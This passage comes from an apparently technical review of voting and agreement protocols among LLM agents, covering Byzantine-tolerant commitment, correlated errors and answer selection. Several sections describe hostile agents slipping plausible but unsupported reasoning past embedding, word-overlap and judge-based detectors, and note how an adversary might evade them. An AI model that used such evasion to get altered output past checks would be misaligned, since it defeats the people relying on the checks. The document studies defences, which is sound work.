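An older theory, approximate agreement, covers values that don't match exactly. It requires honest participants to end up within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and inside the range of the honest starting values. Suppose three honest sensors read 24.98, 25.00 and 25.01 degrees, and a Byzantine sensor sends 54.17 to one of them and 0 to another. Each honest sensor discards the highest and lowest of the four values it has and averages the other two. The sensor that received 54.17 computes 25.005, and the one that received 0 computes 24.99. Repeating this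 brings the honest values as close together as needed.

The same idea extends to vectors, so in principle agents could apply it to embeddings of their answers. But an average of vectors isn't a text that anyone can read or act on. When honest answers vary a lot, a bad answer may also lie within their range, so staying inside that range is a weak guarantee. The agents also end up with close but not identical values, so their signatures still don't match.

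### Signing a meaning

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to get agents to sign the meaning of an answer. They used 50 claims about the climate and assigned ten agents to each claim, up to two of which could be hostile ($n=10$, $f=2$). Each agent received some evidence and returned a verdict (supported, refuted or insufficient evidence), a list of the evidence it relied on and a short rationale.

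The protocol first groups the answers by verdict. It abstains if the largest group has fewer than five members, which is $2f+1$. Otherwise there are three possible outcomes:

- **Semantic commitment.** The protocol embeds the answers in the largest group and looks for at least five within 0.65 radians (37 degrees) of one of them. If it finds them, it computes a central vector, rounds it, and has the agents sign a hash of the vector and the verdict.
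- **Verdict commitment.** If the answers are too spread out but the verdict leads by at least one vote, the agents sign the verdict alone.
- **Abort.** If neither is possible, the protocol abstains and records the reason.

When the hostile agents could not see the honest answers in advance, 74% of claims ended in a semantic commitment, 16% in a verdict commitment and 10% in an abort.

One semantic commitment chose the wrong verdict. The honest agents had split five to three, the two hostile agents tied the vote at five to five by siding with the three, and the protocol's tie-break rule picked the wrong side. The protocol had checked the size of the lead only for verdict commitments. Requiring a lead of at least one vote for both kinds of commitment removed the error but lowered the share of claims decided from 90% to 88%.

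Rounding the vector is meant to give every honest agent the same value to sign, but nearly equal vectors can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When Xu and colleagues recomputed their embeddings with a different software setup, individual coordinates changed by up to 0.00000036. They estimate that even with an average change of only 0.00000001, two agents rounding 768 coordinates to the nearest millionth would get the same vector less than 0.1% of the time. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would make the vectors match about 97% of the time, even with an average change of 0.00000036, but it could move the vector by a fifth of the 0.65 threshold.

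### The containment lemma

The paper's most general result is a proof that compares two ways of guaranteeing that the winning verdict is also the most common one among honest agents.

The first approach is to count verdicts and require the winner to lead the runner-up by more than $f$ votes, where $f$ is the number of hostile agents. With two hostile agents, the lead must be at least three. If the verdicts split six, three and one, the winner still leads four to three among honest agents even if both hostile agents voted for it.

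The second is to require a large group of answers that agree in meaning as well as verdict. For the guarantee to hold, the group must have more than $(n+f)/2$ members, which here means at least seven of the ten agents. But seven agents with the same meaning also have the same verdict, and only three agents are left to support any other. The verdict therefore leads by at least four votes, and the first rule would have accepted it as well. In general, if $C$ is the group that agrees in meaning,

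$$|C| > \frac{n+f}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{lead} > \frac{n+f}{2}-\frac{n-f}{2} = f$$

A vote on verdicts can therefore decide every case that the meaning test can decide with this guarantee, so adding the meaning test to the vote can't increase the number of cases decided, however large the experiment. The reverse isn't true, since the six-three-one split passes the first rule but has no group of seven.

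Xu and colleagues checked this on their 50 claims. The protocol decided the same claims with and without the meaning test. It decided 72% of all claims, or 64% when hostile agents could read the honest answers first. Semantic commitments that met the stricter condition covered only 34% of claims in the first case and 28% in the second.

The proof uses only the fact that agents who agree in meaning have the same verdict, so a better embedding model or a perfect judge wouldn't change the result. The proof doesn't apply to outputs without a verdict, such as plans, where there is nothing simpler to count.

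### Catching bad reasoning

In a pilot with ten claims, a meaning test failed to keep bad reasoning out of what the agents signed. Xu and colleagues generated proposals that had the same verdict as most honest agents and cited real evidence, but drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Some of this reasoning got into the signed group every time, as it did when the agents voted only on the verdict.

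They then compared several ways of scoring how suspicious a proposal looks. They measured each by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered proposal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The ranges cover two kinds of altered reasoning, with and without an attempt to imitate honest agents:

| What the score measures | AUROC | Altered proposals caught when 5% of honest ones are flagged |
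|---|---|---|
| Distance in a trained embedding model | 0.621–0.744 | 0–8% |
| Words shared with other agents | 0.865–0.982 | 38–80% |
| Evidence cited in common | 0.552–0.614 | 0% |
| Judgement by GPT-4o | 0.775–0.877 | 10–50% |
| Contradiction, by a small entailment model | 0.651–0.654 | 5–25% |

The first three rows use 200 altered proposals on all 50 claims. The last two use 40 on ten claims, so they are less precise.

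With eight honest agents and two hostile ones, a threshold that flags 5% of honest proposals flags 0.4 of them per claim on average. The trained embedding model would catch at most 0.16 altered proposals per claim, so most of the proposals it flagged would be honest. The shared-word score would catch between 0.76 and 1.6. The embedding model had an AUROC of 0.995 in an earlier test where the alterations changed the verdict. It seems to detect which verdict a text supports much better than whether its argument is sound.

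The shared-word score compares a proposal with a list of the words that more than half of the other agents used. It is the number of words that appear in both the proposal and the list, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A low score is suspicious. The calculation gives the same result on every computer, so rounding can't make honest agents disagree about it.

But the score would be a poor general test of meaning. "Take 500 mg every six hours" and "Take 5000 mg every six hours" share five of their seven distinct words. The first sentence shares only two of fourteen with "One 500 mg tablet four times a day, evenly spaced", although the dose is the same. The score probably worked on the climate claims because the altered rationales introduced words that honest agents hadn't used. Xu and colleagues expect that an adversary who used only the honest agents' words could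 defeat it, but they did not test this. All the altered proposals also came from one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

### How far apart honest agents are

Embedding distance failed largely because honest rationales vary so much. On the ten pilot claims, half of the honest proposals were within 0.528 radians of the centre of the honest group, but the 90th percentile was 0.992 (about 0.94 over all 50 claims), far beyond the threshold of 0.65. The median distance for altered proposals was between 0.58 and 0.85, depending on the kind of alteration. Any threshold loose enough to keep 90% of the honest proposals would therefore also accept a typical altered one.

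Tightening the threshold from 0.85 to 0.45 radians raised the share of altered proposals admitted from 85% to 100%. At 0.45 radians, no group was close enough for a semantic commitment, so the protocol always fell back on the verdict and admitted everyone who voted for it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter based on meaning can work when honest agents' proposals differ this much, whether it uses embeddings, entailment or a model judge. The evidence against embeddings is strong, but the claim about judges goes too far. GPT-4o caught up to half of the altered proposals while flagging 5% of the honest ones, so a judge can detect some alterations, though far from reliably.

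### Changing the output format

The spread depends on what the agents have to write. In a further experiment with eight claims, Xu and colleagues compared three formats: a prose rationale of up to 120 words, a form with fixed fields and no prose, and a short answer of up to six words. The table gives distances from the centre of the honest group, in radians:

| Format | Honest, median | Honest, 90th percentile | Altered, median |
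|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answer | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

Switching from prose to short answers cut the median distance for honest answers to about a twentieth of its previous value, while altered answers stayed as far away as before. A threshold could then separate most honest answers from a typical altered one. Xu and colleagues consider this their most widely applicable finding and recommend restricting the output format before choosing an agreement test.

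The advice is good, but the twenty-fold figure overstates the effect. The 90th percentile fell by only about a third, so some honest answers were still far from the rest. The short-answer format also changed the task, because the agents answered a narrower question taken from the evidence. The form with fixed fields is a fairer test of format alone. It lowered the median by about a quarter and the 90th percentile by 8%. With only eight claims and 16 altered answers per format, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

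Most of the short answers were nearly identical strings, so exact match would have grouped them without embeddings. Restricting the format helped mainly by narrowing the range of answers the agents actually gave, so that a test of meaning was hardly needed.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose two agents tell a patient not to take any more paracetamol today. One says this because the patient has liver disease, and the other because the patient has already taken the daily maximum. Their verdicts match, and a signed record of the verdict would be the same whichever reason was true. Tomorrow only the first reason will still apply, so a doctor who sees just the verdict won't know what to do next.

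This experiment gave no sign that agreement on reasons makes verdicts more reliable. When the hostile agents couldn't see the honest answers in advance, the verdict differed from the dataset's label in ten of the 37 semantic commitments and one of the eight verdict commitments. The second group is small and consists of claims on which the agents' reasoning varied more, so the comparison doesn't show that semantic commitments are less reliable.

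A signed vector preserves some information about the agents' reasons. Xu and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use it to detect altered summaries of the agents' reasoning without having the original texts, which a hospital might have deleted for privacy. The auditor measures how far each summary is from the signed vector. Over 350 summaries, of which 200 were altered, this method had an AUROC of 0.741. A record of the verdict alone gave 0.5, because every summary had the right verdict. An ordinary hash of the texts also gave 0.5, because even a faithful paraphrase has a different hash.

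At a threshold that rejected 5% of faithful summaries, the auditor would catch only 21% of altered ones. The vector was better at detecting replaced reasoning (0.770) than at detecting conclusions that were slightly too broad or too narrow (0.617). If the hospital keeps the signed texts, the vector adds nothing, because the auditor can recompute it from them or read the reasons.

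## What can agents vote on when whole outputs never match?

Ordinary redundancy depends on there being one right answer. If a computer makes an error 1% of the time and its errors are independent, running a calculation three times and keeping the majority result lowers the error rate to about 0.03%. Correct runs always match, so the vote goes wrong only if at least two runs fail. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this method doesn't carry over to tasks with many good answers. Suppose a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If the agents can't recognize each other's good answers, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest, and no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

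Christiano wanted to build a strong agent out of many calls to weaker ones. If such a system combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and a single bad one spoils the result, it fails nearly 10% of the time. He used the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of bringing the failure rate back down.

### Approving each other's proposals

In Christiano's scheme, three agents discuss the task and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, a method known as approval voting. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

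Suppose each agent has a small, independent probability $\varepsilon$ of being bad. Two or more of the three are bad with probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$, and the scheme then fails. Exactly one is bad with probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If $w$ is the chance that its proposal beats the two good ones, the failure rate of the whole scheme is roughly

$$3w\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$$

Choosing at random would make $w$ one third, which gives a failure rate of about $\varepsilon$, no better than a single agent. So the scheme helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals more often than chance. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, lowering $w$ to 0.1 cuts the failure rate to about 0.3%. In the best case, $w$ is zero and the rate is about 0.03%, as in ordinary redundancy. Christiano writes this best case as $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$.

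Voting can also make the result worse. If the two good agents approve of every proposal and the bad agent approves only of its own, the bad proposal wins with three votes, while each good proposal gets two. The failure rate is then about 3%, three times that of a single agent.

Christiano also assumes the agents are about equally capable. A much cleverer bad agent might get its own proposal accepted, or use its vote to favour whichever of the other two proposals has a flaw that the good agents can't see. Criticizing each other's proposals also leaves the agents less time for the task.

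One reader objected that the scheme needs agents to have a low chance of failure on every input, since voting makes failure more likely on questions where each agent usually fails. The same reader asked why failures would be random, when something in the input seems a more likely cause. Christiano treats inputs that reliably make agents fail as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

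### Plans that only one agent knows

Tasks with several actions are harder, because an action may make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three agents are rebuilding the charity's website, and one proposes deleting the old payment page first. That may be a good first step if the agent has worked out what will replace the page. But if this action wins the vote, the other two agents don't have the plan they need to continue. The group has in effect handed the whole task to one agent, and the others can't correct it if it later fails.

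Christiano says the agents have to turn their private plans into a shared one that any of them could carry out. Two agents sharing a plan would also be enough, if the third could settle a later disagreement between them. MAKER didn't face this difficulty in the Towers of Hanoi, because the prompt gave every agent the same strategy and the current position.

Agents can vote more simply by choosing from a list of candidates, giving a verdict on one output, or voting on each part of an output separately. These methods avoid having to decide whether two whole outputs match, but they require judging, respectively, which candidate is best, whether an output is acceptable, and whether the winning parts fit together.

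### Voting on a list of candidates

Meyerson and colleagues had agents vote from a list of candidates in a more general version of MAKER, which has to work out its own steps. An agent splits the task into two simpler ones and says how to combine their results. To multiply 12,345 by 67,890, one agent might split the first number into 12,000 and 345, while another splits the second into 67,000 and 890. Both splits work, but they don't match, so the system collects $2k-1$ candidate splits and has other agents vote for one of them. The first candidate to get $k$ votes wins. If none does, the one with the most votes wins.

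The system chooses solutions to the small tasks in the same way. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, raising $k$ increased accuracy to 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. Raising $k$ also adds candidates, which may explain some of the gain. Multiplication is also an easy test, because the system could have compared the final answers by exact match.

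Good candidates on a list can take votes from each other. Suppose four of five candidates are good, and six of nine voters can tell which. If those six split their votes two, two, one and one, and the other three choose the bad candidate, the bad candidate wins. This has the same effect as a false split. Approval voting would prevent this, because each good candidate would get six votes and the bad one three.

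Agents may approve too many answers. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found that approval voting failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases because agents often voted for every answer, which caused ties.

### Seven ways to decide

Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision protocols, keeping everything else the same. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert, discussed every question for up to five rounds. In the three consensus protocols, the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. In the four voting protocols, the agents voted after the third round, and a tie led to more discussion. Depending on the protocol, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

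The table gives average scores. SQuAD 2.0 is scored by word overlap with the right answer, and the other figures are percentages correct.

| Test | Single agent, reasoning step by step | Approval voting | Other three voting protocols | Three consensus protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 53.1 | 43.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder knowledge | 32.2 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
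| GPQA, difficult science | 29.9 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading | 53.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning in several steps | 55.5 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 29.5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge questions, where it was 2.8 points better on average, and that voting suits reasoning, where it was 13.2 points better. Both conclusions are shaky. Nearly all of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSR, and on StrategyQA the difference was 0.2 points. On the knowledge tests, some protocols' scores had standard deviations of four or five points across three runs. With three agents, the first two consensus rules appear to be identical, because two out of three is 66.7%, yet their scores on StrategyQA differed by 3.5 points. Most of these tests also have short answers, so the results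 may not apply to long outputs.

A further experiment on StrategyQA suggests that agents should work alone before they vote. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average when each agent drafted an answer before seeing the others' answers, and by 7.4 points when the agents saw only each other's latest answers, without discussion. More rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower accuracy slightly.

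### Voting on verdicts

Agents can also vote on one output at a time, for instance on whether a step in a proof is valid. The votes are then easy to count. In *SLMJury* (2026), three judges each mark a solution correct, incorrect or undefined. The verdict is "correct" or "incorrect" if at least two judges choose that label, and otherwise "undefined", which is a form of abstention.

A majority vote by a panel of judges stops one unusually strict or lenient judge from deciding the result. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judged answers one assertion at a time, and the strictest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.1% of the judgements. If three judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict always matches the middle judge's. The panel then does exactly as well as that judge would alone, but nobody has to know in advance which judge that is.

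Another drawback of yes-or-no verdicts is that all the mistaken judges vote the same way, as in any vote with only two options. *STRIVE* (2026) tested panels on 30 difficult items about plausibility. A panel of the five weaker judges was right on 33% of them, compared with 47% for its best member, and a panel of the six stronger judges also trailed its best member, by 9 points. On larger tests, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that the panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one set of questions and trailed it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others.

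The options agents can vote for also affect the result. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes panels of three judges that checked claims against evidence. When the judges could not vote that the evidence conflicted, the panels gave a one-sided verdict on 88.7% of the claims with conflicting evidence. Adding that option lowered the figure to 18.7%, but accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted fell from 95% to 78%.

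In almost half of the remaining one-sided verdicts, one judge had reported the conflict but the other two outvoted it. This is a serious weakness of majority voting when a single flaw makes an output wrong. If one agent finds a counterexample to a proof step, it doesn't matter how many others thought the step was valid. A counterexample is usually easy to check, so a better rule would delay the vote until someone has checked it.

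### Voting part by part

Long outputs that never match as wholes may still agree in many parts, so a system can hold a separate vote on each part. But the winning parts may contradict each other even if each agent's output is consistent.

Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, gives the example of a committee deciding whether to deploy a network protocol. Everyone agrees that it should be deployed if and only if it is both secure and scalable. With three agents, the votes might be:

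| | Secure? | Scalable? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority says that the protocol is secure and scalable, but also that the committee should not deploy it. This is called the discursive dilemma. Lawyers met it in courts with several judges, where a majority can find that there was a valid contract, a majority can find that the defendant broke it, and a majority can still find the defendant not liable.

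*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two ways to avoid the contradiction. The premise-based procedure takes votes on security and scalability and derives the decision from the results, which here means deploying the protocol. The conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on whether to deploy, and here the result is not to. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that the premise-based procedure accepts everything the conclusion-based one accepts. If most agents want to deploy, those agents are also a majority for both premises.

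Which procedure is better depends on whether it is worse to deploy a bad protocol or reject a good one. Suppose each of three agents judges each property correctly 80% of the time, and all these judgements are independent. If the protocol is secure and scalable, the group deploys it 80% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 70% under the conclusion-based one. If it is secure but not scalable, the group wrongly deploys it 9.3% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 6.9% under the conclusion-based one. The conclusion-based procedure is safer but rejects more good protocols. It also leaves the group without agreed reasons for its decision.

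### Parts that don't fit together

The same thing can happen when agents assemble software. Suppose three agents choose components for a server with 8 GB of memory, and a cache, a search index and an image service each need 3 GB. One agent chooses the cache and the index, another the cache and the image service, and the third the index and the image service. Each configuration needs 6 GB, so it fits. But every component has two of the three votes, so voting on each component separately selects all three, which need 9 GB, more than the server has.

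*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) proves that, with an odd number of voters and yes-or-no parts, majorities can break the rules only if the rules can't be written as restrictions on single parts and pairs of parts. For example, if the only rule is that the cache and the index are incompatible, a part-by-part vote is safe. Installing both would require a majority for each, and any two majorities share at least one agent, who would have had to break the rule by choosing both.

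This protection depends on absolute majorities. Suppose two of five agents choose web framework A, each with a different database driver. The other three choose three different frameworks, but two of them use driver X. Framework A and driver X each win a plurality with two votes, although no agent combined them and they may not work together.

Splitting an output into separate votes can also produce an invalid result. Suppose a server needs exactly one of three databases, three agents each prefer a different one, and the system holds a yes-or-no vote on each database. Every database loses by two votes to one, so the server gets none. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos, 2016) shows that a better way of counting can't solve this. If a rule decides each question separately, never returns an answer that nobody gave and always produces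 a valid combination, it must copy the same agent every time. The practical remedy is to hold a single vote with all three databases as options. If that vote ties, picking any of the tied databases gives a working server.

Combining numerical estimates can also produce inconsistent results. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who each give consistent estimates of a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Taking averages instead of medians also gives inconsistent figures. Calculating GDP from the other two medians would make the figures consistent, and is the numerical version of the premise-based procedure.

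Dietrich and List also describe a rule that considers only consistent combinations and returns the one with the smallest total distance from the agents' answers. For the server, distance could be the number of components on which two configurations differ. The rule would then never select a configuration with all three components, but someone has to write down the memory limit first. Many constraints on which parts of a report or plan fit together are hard to write down, so a person or a model would have to check the combined result.

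### Choosing an answer or blending several

Another option is to have a language model read several answers and blend them into a new one. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared this with two ways of choosing a whole answer. The study used 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, ethics and summarization. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer to every task, and the final answer came from one of three methods:

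- **Judges.** Three other models compared the answers in pairs, and the answer with the best overall score won.
- **Vote.** The three agents that had written the answers each voted for the best one, with ties broken at random.
- **Blending.** Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer that combined elements of all three.

Judges then compared each result with the best answer from a run that used only Claude Opus. In the table, 0.5 means that the two were equally good, and a tie counts as half a win:

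| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Blending | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges also picked the winners in the first row, so they were partly grading their own choices. The independent judges, who are a fairer test, ranked the three methods in the same order, but the lead of the original judges' picks over the Opus baseline shrank by about two thirds. The independent figures come from only two models, because a third model called 99.6% of its comparisons ties.

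The original judges also agreed little with each other on the first row, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.095 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One judge gave the chosen answers a win rate of 0.958 and another 0.595. A selection method that depends on judgement may therefore give quite different results with a different judge.

Voting may have done poorly more because of who voted than because of how the system counted the votes. If each agent voted for its own answer, every vote would be a three-way tie and the system would choose at random.

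Maryanskyy also had the judges choose among three answers from Claude Opus, which gave a win rate of 0.512. The independent judges declared ties in all 756 of their verdicts on these results. Maryanskyy takes this as evidence that answers from copies of one model don't differ enough for a judge to choose between them. But the baseline was also the best answer from an Opus-only run, so the judges may sometimes have been comparing a text with itself.

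The study tested only one round of blending by one model, which is too little to rule out the method, especially since combining fragments of software patches has worked well.

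## How often do agents agree on the same wrong answer?

If most agents make the same mistake, voting will pick the wrong answer even with a perfect agreement test. Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

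Software engineers studied shared mistakes among human programmers in the 1980s, and researchers have now repeated the best-known experiment with AI coding agents.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a missile-interceptor program. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. But programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, with eight failing at once on two inputs, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

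Voting still removed 94% of failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about once per million inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about 40.

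Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students said that the experiment used careless methods and that their own experiments at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied that they found no evidence that the latest UCLA study had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

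Critics also disagreed with Knight and Leveson about what counts as a failure. If two programs in a group of three give different wrong outputs on the same input, there is no majority and the group returns nothing. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the purpose of voting is to keep the system working, but the critics did not count it as a wrong result. The right choice depends on whether the system can safely abstain.

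The critics also thought it too strict to compare all 241 outputs as a block. Knight and Leveson reported that voting on each output separately gave identical results. This suggests that the programs that failed together probably got the same outputs wrong. If they had usually been wrong about different outputs, the separate votes should have produced the right answer for some groups of programs.

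The bugs were often different, and sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, but they all affected the calculation that the input required. Even a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a specification should prescribe. The latest UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the interceptor specification, and it set out algorithms and intermediate values. Knight and Leveson argued that this left the programmers little room to differ. People who set tasks for AI agents must also decide how much to prescribe. Specifying the output format makes correct answers easier to match, but if the task also specifies the method, every agent may make the same mistake.

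### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language each write one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. A program failed on one of the million random inputs if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

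At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. Yet the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

Both results make sense if most of the shared failures come from one cluster of programs. The totals come out exactly as published if 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on another ten. The 5,406 groups of three that include at least two of the 18 then fail on all 419 inputs. The 46 groups that include both of the other two programs fail on the other ten, and the remaining 11,844 groups never fail.

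Comparing 429 with 115 understates how strongly the failures were related. If failures were independent, a shared failure would usually involve only two programs, and only the 46 groups containing both would fail. When 18 programs fail on the same input, 5,406 groups fail. Groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures, instead of 131, if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates.

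The drop from 387 to 131 also overstates the benefit of voting, because a single program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged about 173. None of the admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed, so in hindsight any one of them would have been at least as good as a vote. Ron and colleagues show that voting can help even when programs don't fail independently, but their evidence comes from one small programming task.

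### A shared mistake and an ambiguous specification

Most of the shared failures came from a geometric mistake. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. If the limit is 2.2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

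Two other conditions were ambiguous because the specification doesn't say whether to measure the inside or the outside angle formed by three points. In exact arithmetic, either choice gives the same result. But the specification's comparison routine treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the results can differ when the angle is very close to the threshold. Some programs written with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro counted as wrong because they measured the outside angle and the reference measured the inside one.

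Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems fair for the angles but not for the circles, where the programs used the wrong formula.

More voting can't resolve an ambiguity in the task. It only shows which reading is more popular among the agents, and the user may have meant the other one. Clarifying the task can fix this, as it did in Ravuri and Amarasinghe's experiment.

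### Do different models make different mistakes?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems. If two programs fail independently, and one fails four of 20 tests while the other fails five, they will share one failure on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this calculation predicts, and 72% did on edge cases. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so some of the extra shared failures may only reflect differences in difficulty.

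Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Using different programming languages helped a little, but asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Changing the model is therefore a better first step than changing the prompt for getting varied errors.

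Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would match a third of the time if they chose at random, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models were more likely to match if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and more accurate models made more similar errors. For programs, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models.

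### The popularity trap

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, had ten small open models write ten programs each for every problem. They then chose ten of the 100 programs to test, and counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed. One method chose the programs whose code was most similar to the rest. Another chose programs that differed as much as possible from each other. The table gives the number of problems solved:

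| How the ten programs were chosen | HumanEval-Java (164 bugs) | Defects4J (525 bugs) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the rest | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Least similar to the rest | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| Most different from each other | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| First program from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| All ten from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Upper bound: any of the 100 correct | 141 | 205 | 185 |

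On Defects4J, a set of bugs from real Java projects, the upper bound was 83% above the best single model, but choosing the most similar programs solved only 25 problems. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap". Models often write similar wrong code, so choosing by consensus favours their shared mistakes.

The comparison is unfair to consensus, though. A set of ten different programs is more likely to include one that passes than a set of ten near-copies, which is barely better than a single copy. A vote returns only one answer, so a fairer test would compare the most typical program with one chosen some other way. The experiment also measured how similar the code was, not whether the programs behaved alike.

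Choosing programs for diversity is a good way to use a limited testing budget, but it doesn't replace a vote because something still has to identify the correct program among the ten. In the paper, this strategy achieved up to 95% of the upper bound with small models on HumanEval-Java. With all ten models, it reached about 80% on Defects4J, and on LiveCodeBench it did worse than taking the first program from each model.

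### How much does voting leave behind?

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, answer 100 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems with unusually large numbers. The agents read each other's reasoning and revised their answers twice before voting, so their answers were not independent. After the revisions, at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the plurality vote was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

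Discussion probably caused most of that 32.3-point gap. After reading the other agents' reasoning, an agent with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. When the agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the vote was right 48.3% of the time. The gap was the largest of six in the paper, and the others ranged from 5.7 to 24.3 points.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found gaps of 13.1 to 14.4 points in other systems whose agents communicate. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* reports that on LiveCodeBench, always picking the best of five programs would score 11.7 points higher than taking the first. Choosing a program with the tests supplied with the problem recovered 8.1 of those points, and choosing with tests written by a model recovered 2.7.

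The score for ideal selection also includes lucky guesses. If ten agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but 15 random guessers would reach 98.7% if every question had four options. A selector could not recognize a lucky guess without another way to work out the answer, so the gap on multiple-choice tests exaggerates what better selection could achieve.

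### Checking where the reasoning diverges

A correct minority sometimes has better reasoning than the majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that looks for such cases. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps, compares the steps using embeddings, and merges similar ones into a tree. Agents that reason alike share a path, which forks where their reasoning diverges. At each fork, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

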